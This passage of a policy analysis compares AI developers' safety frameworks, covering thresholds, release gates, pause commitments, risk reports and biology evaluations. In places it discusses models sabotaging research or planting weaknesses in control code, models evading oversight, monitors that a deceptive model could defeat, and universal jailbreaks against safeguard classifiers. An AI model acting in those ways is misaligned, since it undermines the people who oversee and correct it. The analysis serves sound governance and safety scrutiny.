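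This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of safeguards against misuse by customers, since a good research assistant does not directly help anyone build a weapon. It is a weaker reason to omit safeguards against misalignment, because OpenAI's staff would use the model to build its successors, and the company worries elsewhere in the framework that models might plant weaknesses in the code meant to control them. Stein-Perlman wanted misalignment safeguards for internal use in this category too.

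### The old and new gates

| Decision | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at High | Harden security by the time a model reaches High, with examples of what this "might require" | Apply a long list of required practices | Clearer |
| External release at High | Only if safeguards lower the risk score to Medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Better method, less definite standard |
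| Internal use at High | No extra safeguards required beyond security | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Stronger |
| Development at Critical | Only if safeguards lower the risk score to High or below | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical standards | Stricter at first, then dependent on the new standards |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including at each doubling of effective compute | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts suggest severe risk | Weaker for models still in training |

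OpenAI's 2023 limit of medium risk for release applied to risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that was High without them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, therefore overstated the change when they reported for Fortune that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk.

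Mowshowitz called the new release rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but also "not a functional change". Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI can release much the same models as before but outsiders have less to hold it to. Under the old rule, a biology rating of Medium with safeguards in place meant that a model could help existing experts create a known threat but could not give people with basic training meaningful help. That was a definite target for safeguards, which OpenAI had not yet needed but which would have mattered as soon as a model reached High.

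The old target was less useful than it looked because OpenAI planned to check it with tests that barely accounted for jailbreaks. Version 2 improves how safeguards are examined but sets no common level that they must reach.

### The halt at Critical

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified any Critical standards, so a model that reached the Critical level would have triggered an immediate halt to development. This was stricter than the 2023 rule, which allowed development to continue if safeguards lowered the risk to High and included an exception, absent from the new rule, for work that improved safety.

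But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standards, and the framework's only minimum for them is the general rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk during development. The framework also does not specify whether "further development" means work on the Critical model alone or also on related models.

Version 2 is less clear than the 2023 framework about when OpenAI must halt training. In 2023, a forecast that a model would reach Critical was enough to stop training until OpenAI had safeguards in place. Version 2 requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but its instruction to halt applies to models that reach the threshold. Mowshowitz repeated his earlier argument that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. He knew of no safeguards that would be adequate at that level and wanted OpenAI to say whether it agreed.

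OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected "to further update" the framework before it had one. It did not commit to doing so, and it left the hardest part of the framework for later. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it was still using the 2025 definition. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework.

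### When a rival releases without safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI reduce its own safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The argument is that OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

The formula for expected harm shows when this argument works. In the earlier invented example, an open model raised the success rate of attacks from 1 to 5 percent and annual harm from $20 million to $100 million. If a rival has already released that model, a second model that is no better may add almost no harm. But if OpenAI's model raises the success rate to 8 percent, annual harm rises by another $60 million, to $160 million. A rival's carelessness therefore does little to justify a release by a developer whose model is more capable, as Mowshowitz also warned.

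OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause, mainly because it required OpenAI to admit publicly what it was doing, but he did not trust the company to remain more careful than its rivals. Mowshowitz thought the clause created good incentives but wanted OpenAI to name the other developer. He also suggested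 that a trusted outsider compare the two companies' safeguards, so that neither could accuse the other of being reckless.

These changes would help, because OpenAI could be more protective than a company with no safeguards and still have weak ones. OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without formally using the clause. The advisory group considers other developers' High and Critical models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this happens.

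### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, testers must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must be new, meaning people could not cause it in the same way with 2021 tools. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or be unable to remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but not which ones it failed. The company argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. OpenAI had rated all seven models in its published scorecards Medium for persuasion, and no other category had as many Medium ratings.

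Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision looked like a mistake as models became more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said OpenAI had ignored the particular danger to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion was difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than biological or cyber threats, so usage rules were a reasonable way to handle it. Stein-Perlman also thought removing the category was right, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

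The researcher's argument is stronger for propaganda than for the Critical level OpenAI described in 2023, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that such harm could be irreversible because the people affected would no longer want to reverse it. Usage rules would also offer little protection if the model itself did the manipulating. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for this extreme case while leaving ordinary political persuasion to its usage policies.

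Legal requirements later led OpenAI to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation among its main risk categories. The company published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules.

### What counts as sufficient

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized OpenAI for not saying how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. He noted that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous model, so the phrase clarifies very little. If refusals stop 95 percent of harmful requests and monitors stop 90 percent of the rest, 0.5 percent get through. That rate might be acceptable for minor cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, and the framework doesn't set a limit for either.

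OpenAI requires staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it sets none in the framework. It describes its example safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist, and says that many of the techniques need more research. There is a good case for this flexibility, because a model for a few known laboratories needs different protection from one open to the public, but OpenAI could still have stated a maximum acceptable risk, or at least described the attackers its safeguards had to withstand. The security appendix has the same weakness. It requires strong authentication, continuous monitoring and independent audits, but Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it expected to stop and to publish the results of attempted break-ins.

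The people who judge whether safeguards are sufficient work for the company. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". As in 2023, the leadership can act without the advisory group, and only the board can overrule the leadership. The new text no longer mentions consulting the board when appointing the group's members.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands. They concluded that it demands no risk evaluations and allows the chief executive to release dangerous models against the advisory group's recommendations. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 types of AI risk and found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them.

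The finding about the chief executive's power is sound, although the 2023 framework granted the same power. The more general conclusion is less informative, partly because the researchers reason that a framework is only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could require anything. They also criticise OpenAI for encouraging the release of models with Medium capabilities, which the 2023 rules already allowed. Many of the 21 low-priority risks, such as unfair discrimination, fall outside the framework's stated purpose of preventing severe harm.

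OpenAI weakened several outside checks and testing promises. In 2023 it had promised independent audits of its scorecard evaluations. Version 2 provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because he thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. The company also shifted priority from annual safety drills to continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

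Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI's list of changes describes the new testing method as more detailed but does not mention that the company had made fine-tuning conditional.

The April 2025 framework made stronger disclosure commitments than the 2023 version, which had not committed OpenAI to publishing its scorecards. For major deployments, OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. If a model is above the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards, though it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory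 group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

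## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft rate models before safeguards

Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide whether a model has reached a specified level of dangerous ability, as OpenAI has done since April 2025. Microsoft grades models on a four-level scale, as OpenAI did before then. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all give models some kind of pre-mitigation rating, but they use it for different decisions and publish different amounts about it.

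### Anthropic's policies from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe both how dangerous a model was and how well the company had to protect it. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using Capability Thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs to describe sets of safeguards. A model that crossed certain thresholds needed the stricter ASL-3 standard for deployment, security, or both.

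The 2024 policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model might be dangerous. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The policy called for tests on models without safety training. Anthropic dropped an earlier rule about how much computing power testers should use for elicitation and told them to match the effort of likely attackers. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

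### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out because the model had more knowledge of these weapons than its predecessors. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and kept testing.

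Anthropic had planned four layers of protection for deployment: limiting who could use the model with fewer restrictions, screening prompts and answers in real time, analysing conversations afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. These safeguards were ready at launch, so the unresolved rating changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working under pressure from a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reasoned that the CBRN danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the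 model private, but weaker if an insider publishes the weights, because one such leak would give everyone an unguarded copy.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic did much of this work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its more capable models.

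### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. The new policy has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What it describes | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
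| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could create and use a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors them, and the level of risk |
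| Automated research and development | AI can replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, test alignment, and improve attacks on its own safeguards |

Unlike OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, this policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so a model could become far better at hacking without crossing any of the policy's thresholds.

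Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself, and it does not promise to meet them unilaterally. For automated research, for example, it says a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth security level defined by RAND, a US research institute that grades protections for model weights by the attackers they should stop.

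Anthropic's policy no longer requires testers to remove safety training. The company must put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, including with capability tests, but it says it cannot yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bowen and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic tested versions of Claude that seldom refuse. It may well still do so, but the current policy does not require it.

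### Anthropic's commitments to pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy any model that needed safeguards the company did not have. Version 3.0 replaced this promise with narrower commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
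| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last row, but it follows from the others. A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in that situation. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger either promise to delay.

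Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

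*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, says the old promises were meant to give a company's staff an urgent reason to build certain protections, by declaring that the company could not safely train a model without them. Anthropic now hopes to create the same pressure with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Missing a goal may be embarrassing, but it would not stop a product, as a missing safeguard would have under the old rule.

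In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding anything in return.

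Both objections have merit. An unconditional promise to pause does little if nobody expects the company to keep it, but a promise that lapses when a rival is careless gives that rival no reason to be more careful. Anthropic's argument justifies having an exception better than it justifies one this broad. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause as the general rule and made an exception only when it could show that a particular rival made pausing harmful. Instead, the duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals.

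In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) also reported a training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

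In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing it down by law. The episode is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold models back without the old promise. However, a voluntary pause has no set condition for ending, so outsiders cannot check whether the company has met one.

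### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to a system card for each new model. The report covers all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the "leftover risk" after safeguards, so the main rating is post-mitigation. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. That judgment is the closest thing to a pre-mitigation rating, although two of the four thresholds also depend on how people use the models or how fast the company progresses.

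Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Several concern whether the models have harmful tendencies, and others concern whether the company's monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe. A reader who doubts the monitoring can set aside the claims that depend on it and assess the rest of the argument. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is of limited use as a check if the concern is that Claude might be deceptive.

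Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, noted that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had also worsened, this time retroactively. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that conversations with contractors had run without the biological filters for eleven months. The filters do not change what the models know about biology, so this error affected only the post-mitigation rating. The February estimate alone did not show how much depended on the filters.

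The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of applying the policy, approve each report and decide whether the company may go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

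METR has reviewed the automated research sections of both 2026 reports. Anthropic argued in February that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July had posed low risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had access to private data for this work, so redactions alone do not explain the disagreement.

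### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic considers the automated research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

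Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which makes its models' effective scale 9 times larger. To double that rate, the company would have to increase effective scale by a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

To cross the threshold, the new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI brings it back to 9. AI has then doubled the pace, because growth by a factor of 3 a year takes two years to reach a factor of 9. But the company is progressing no faster than it used to, so it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic adopted this reading in July 2026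 because such a trend might continue steadily rather than accelerate.

This differs greatly from a score on a helpful-only model. The evidence is the company's own progress, so refusals hardly matter and no test before release can settle the question. The security blog's post on the August report noted that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so the company could no longer rely on them to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

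On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that this model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because Anthropic based the filing on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

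Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead covers models it will "imminently develop", so a forecast can trigger it. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has already crossed the threshold. A company could therefore declare that it had entered the most dangerous stage in its policy before it had a model that triggered the strictest review.

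### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind first published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026 and uses risk-management terms more directly than rival frameworks do. It calls for assessing inherent risk, applying safeguards, assessing residual risk, and then deciding whether to accept the risk.

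Google's framework depends mainly on Critical Capability Levels. Google defines these as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so a finding that a model has reached one is explicitly a pre-mitigation rating.

| Area | Critical Capability Level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
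| Cybersecurity | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | People have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
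| Automation of AI research | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Google's security levels follow RAND's scale, except for 2+, which Google added with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google kept a category for manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its framework in 2025.

Google's misuse levels combine capability with risk. Google asks how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI, which depends on the number and skill of attackers as well as on the model. The acceleration level for AI research describes something that has already happened. Google cannot confirm it by testing a new model before anyone uses it, so the company also considers evidence of its own progress.

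Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe risks. One covers weaker help with CBRN attacks. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

### Early-warning tests and alert thresholds

Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before the model's first external release. For each Critical Capability Level, Google's "early warning evaluations" use an alert threshold set low enough to warn the company if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. For example, if a level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and models usually gain up to 15 points between assessments, an alert threshold of 65 would give Google time to prepare.

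If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but Google may raise the alert threshold instead if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability level. Raising the threshold is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by making future warnings less likely, and only insiders can tell whether the change was justified.

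Google tries to give models suitable scaffolding, computing power and other help during tests. But its instructions for the inherent risk assessment do not mention removing refusals, so they do not guarantee that testers use an unprotected model. OpenAI's 2025 framework is clearer on this point.

A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if its abilities have increased materially and Google thinks the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers assume the model has reached a dangerous level and still accept the risk.

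### What Google's assessment gates

| Finding | External release | Internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level reached | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A level for misuse reached | Needs acceptable residual risk and adequate security | Needs adequate security | Needs adequate security |
| A level for AI research or misalignment reached | Needs acceptable residual risk and adequate security | Needs adequate security, and acceptable residual risk if the use is high-risk | Needs adequate security |

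Under the rule in the first row, a pre-mitigation rating has more influence than it does in most frameworks. If the inherent risk assessment places a model below every level, Google considers the model acceptable for release and further development without assessing residual risk. If that assessment underestimated the model, Google would also skip the residual risk check.

When a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and internal reviewers must approve it before release. They can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse such models, and what other companies already offer. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar provision but,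 unlike Google, promises to announce publicly when it lowers its safeguards for this reason.

Google also allows exceptions to the security level it recommends for each threshold. It may accept a lower level if its protections match those on comparable models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.1 of its framework has no separate rule for halting training. A model with inadequate security would not be acceptable for further development, which amounts to a pause, but Google decides what counts as adequate.

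### What readers can learn from a Gemini report

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025 under the previous version of the framework, shows what the company discloses to outsiders. For each area, Google reported whether the model had reached a Critical Capability Level. It found that the model had reached none, though it had crossed the alert threshold in cybersecurity.

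A reader can therefore infer only a yes-or-no pre-mitigation rating. "Not reached" could describe a harmless model or one just below the level, although the alert threshold narrows this down for cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated o1 and o3-mini with safeguards in place, but the report gives no such rating. Google's rules did not require one, because a model below every level is acceptable without further argument. The reader also has to trust that the tests brought out the model's full ability.

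If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public, Google "aims" to share information with governments, but it does not promise to tell the public.

### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. It tracks three abilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Models are first tested on general benchmarks, and those that do well enough get a deeper assessment. Testers may fine-tune the model for the task, connect it to tools or build scaffolds for it, and they should account for the resources of the attackers Microsoft has in mind. Microsoft then rates each ability low, medium, high or critical.

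Under Microsoft's framework, a model rated low or medium can go forward with suitable safeguards. A high or critical rating brings further review and stronger safeguards, after which Microsoft assesses the model again. It can release the model only once the rating is low or medium. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve.

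Microsoft's rating before safeguards can delay a release but cannot forbid it. Even a model rated critical could reach customers if the second assessment put it at medium or below. This is very similar to the release gate in OpenAI's 2023 framework, and it has the same weakness against jailbreaks if the second assessment mostly repeats the first. Microsoft's rule for pausing is broader than OpenAI's was, because it applies to any tracked risk that the company cannot control, not only to a model that is still critical after safeguards.

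Microsoft's rating depends on both a model's ability and how much it adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. The same model could therefore receive a lower rating a year later if someone else has released a better one. Senior executives make the final decision, and must be satisfied that the benefits outweigh the residual risk.

### The December 2025 scores

All of these frameworks leave important judgements to the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how much they leave to the company. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason, supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

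Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
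| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The researchers wanted developers to connect each measure of danger to a measure of protection. To use invented numbers, a company might promise that if a model helps novices complete 60 percent of the steps in making a pathogen, its safeguards will stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. The company would then have to show that stopping this share of attempts keeps the residual risk below a limit set in advance.

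All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues criticised terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" as unmeasurable. Google's later framework, version 3.1, still requires "acceptable" residual risk without giving a number. Developers also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Safeguards against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and were often little more than a list of research topics.

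These findings matter legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a commitment to do what the company considers appropriate is hard to violate.

The scores should be treated with some caution. The criteria came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and applying them involved judgement. The researchers scored only whether a company's documents contained a commitment, without assessing its quality or what the company did in practice. A company with detailed paperwork could therefore outscore a more careful one. Industries with decades of accident data are also a demanding standard for such a new field. But the gap between 18 and 54 percent does not depend on the comparison with those industries, because every practice counted in the higher figure was already in some developer's framework.

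Anthropic also earned its first-place score of 34 percent before it rewrote its policy in 2026, so the score doesn't apply to the current rules. The new policy has more reporting and outside review, but it dropped the unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

### The frameworks compared

Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework rates models by how far they would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. In August 2025, xAI instead set a limit on the finished product, which had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen would therefore pass if it reliably refused to do so.

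| Company and version | What it rates | State of the model | What the result gates | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, and the risk left after safeguards | Not specified in the current policy | Safeguards for each threshold; delay only in certain competitive situations | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus system cards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether a model reaches a capability level | With scaffolding and other help; refusals not addressed | External release, high-risk internal use, and security | Whether the model reached each level |
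| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low, medium, high or critical | Fine-tuned or given tools where useful, then assessed again with safeguards | Release only at low or medium after safeguards; pause if the risk cannot be reduced | The risk classification, without sensitive details |
| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate, high or critical risk | Assessed before and after safeguards | No release at high until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate; development stops at critical | For Llama 3.1, before the framework, one sentence on CBRN tests |
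| xAI, August 2025 | How often the model answers restricted questions | With safeguards | Release | Answer rates in model cards |

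## High ratings and the first dispute over compliance, July 2025 to July 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and runs code to carry out long tasks for its user. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High under its Preparedness Framework, and the rating concerned biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and its main successors the same way, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. A watchdog group then accused the company of breaking a new California law by skipping a safeguard that its framework required at that level.

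### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

A model reaches the High threshold in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this. It rated the model High as a precaution, because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and each new one was a little better.

The evidence was mixed. The helpful-only version was better than earlier models at fixing faulty laboratory procedures, but it still scored below the median expert. On virology problems with images, it did no better than its predecessors. SecureBio found that it performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions about the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates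 the difference.

Seven experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version and reported an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They expected it to be most useful to people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. A novice would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

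OpenAI also gave people with no specialist training in biology written quizzes about a plant toxin and about anthrax. On the toxin quiz, they averaged 44.7 percent with search engines and 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 37.8 percent with search engines and 36.9 percent with ChatGPT agent. The participants used a version with its safeguards on, so these results are evidence about post-mitigation risk and do not show what a novice could do with a stolen copy that never refuses.

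Because it was treating the model as High, OpenAI added several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to keep its answers general when the same knowledge could be used for either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier checked all traffic for biology and passed any matches to a second model, which decided whether the answer was safe to show the user. Staff could ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

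The second model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The UK AI Security Institute found seven "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and OpenAI patched them. OpenAI accepted that others might exist, but argued that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and ban the account.

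OpenAI had been working on these safeguards for more than a year and had them in place at launch. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended this kind of early classification to other developers.

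The case for treating GPT-5 as High the following month was weaker. OpenAI described the model as still "on the cusp" and said its main reason was "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio compared helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 and found them broadly similar. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so GPT-5's higher rating reflected the company's plans more than the model's measured ability.

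Such a precaution is easy only when the developer keeps control of the model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in the same month, after concluding that even fine-tuned versions of the model were below High. If it had treated gpt-oss as High as a precaution, it could not have published the weights, because users could have removed the safeguards.

### The first High model in cybersecurity

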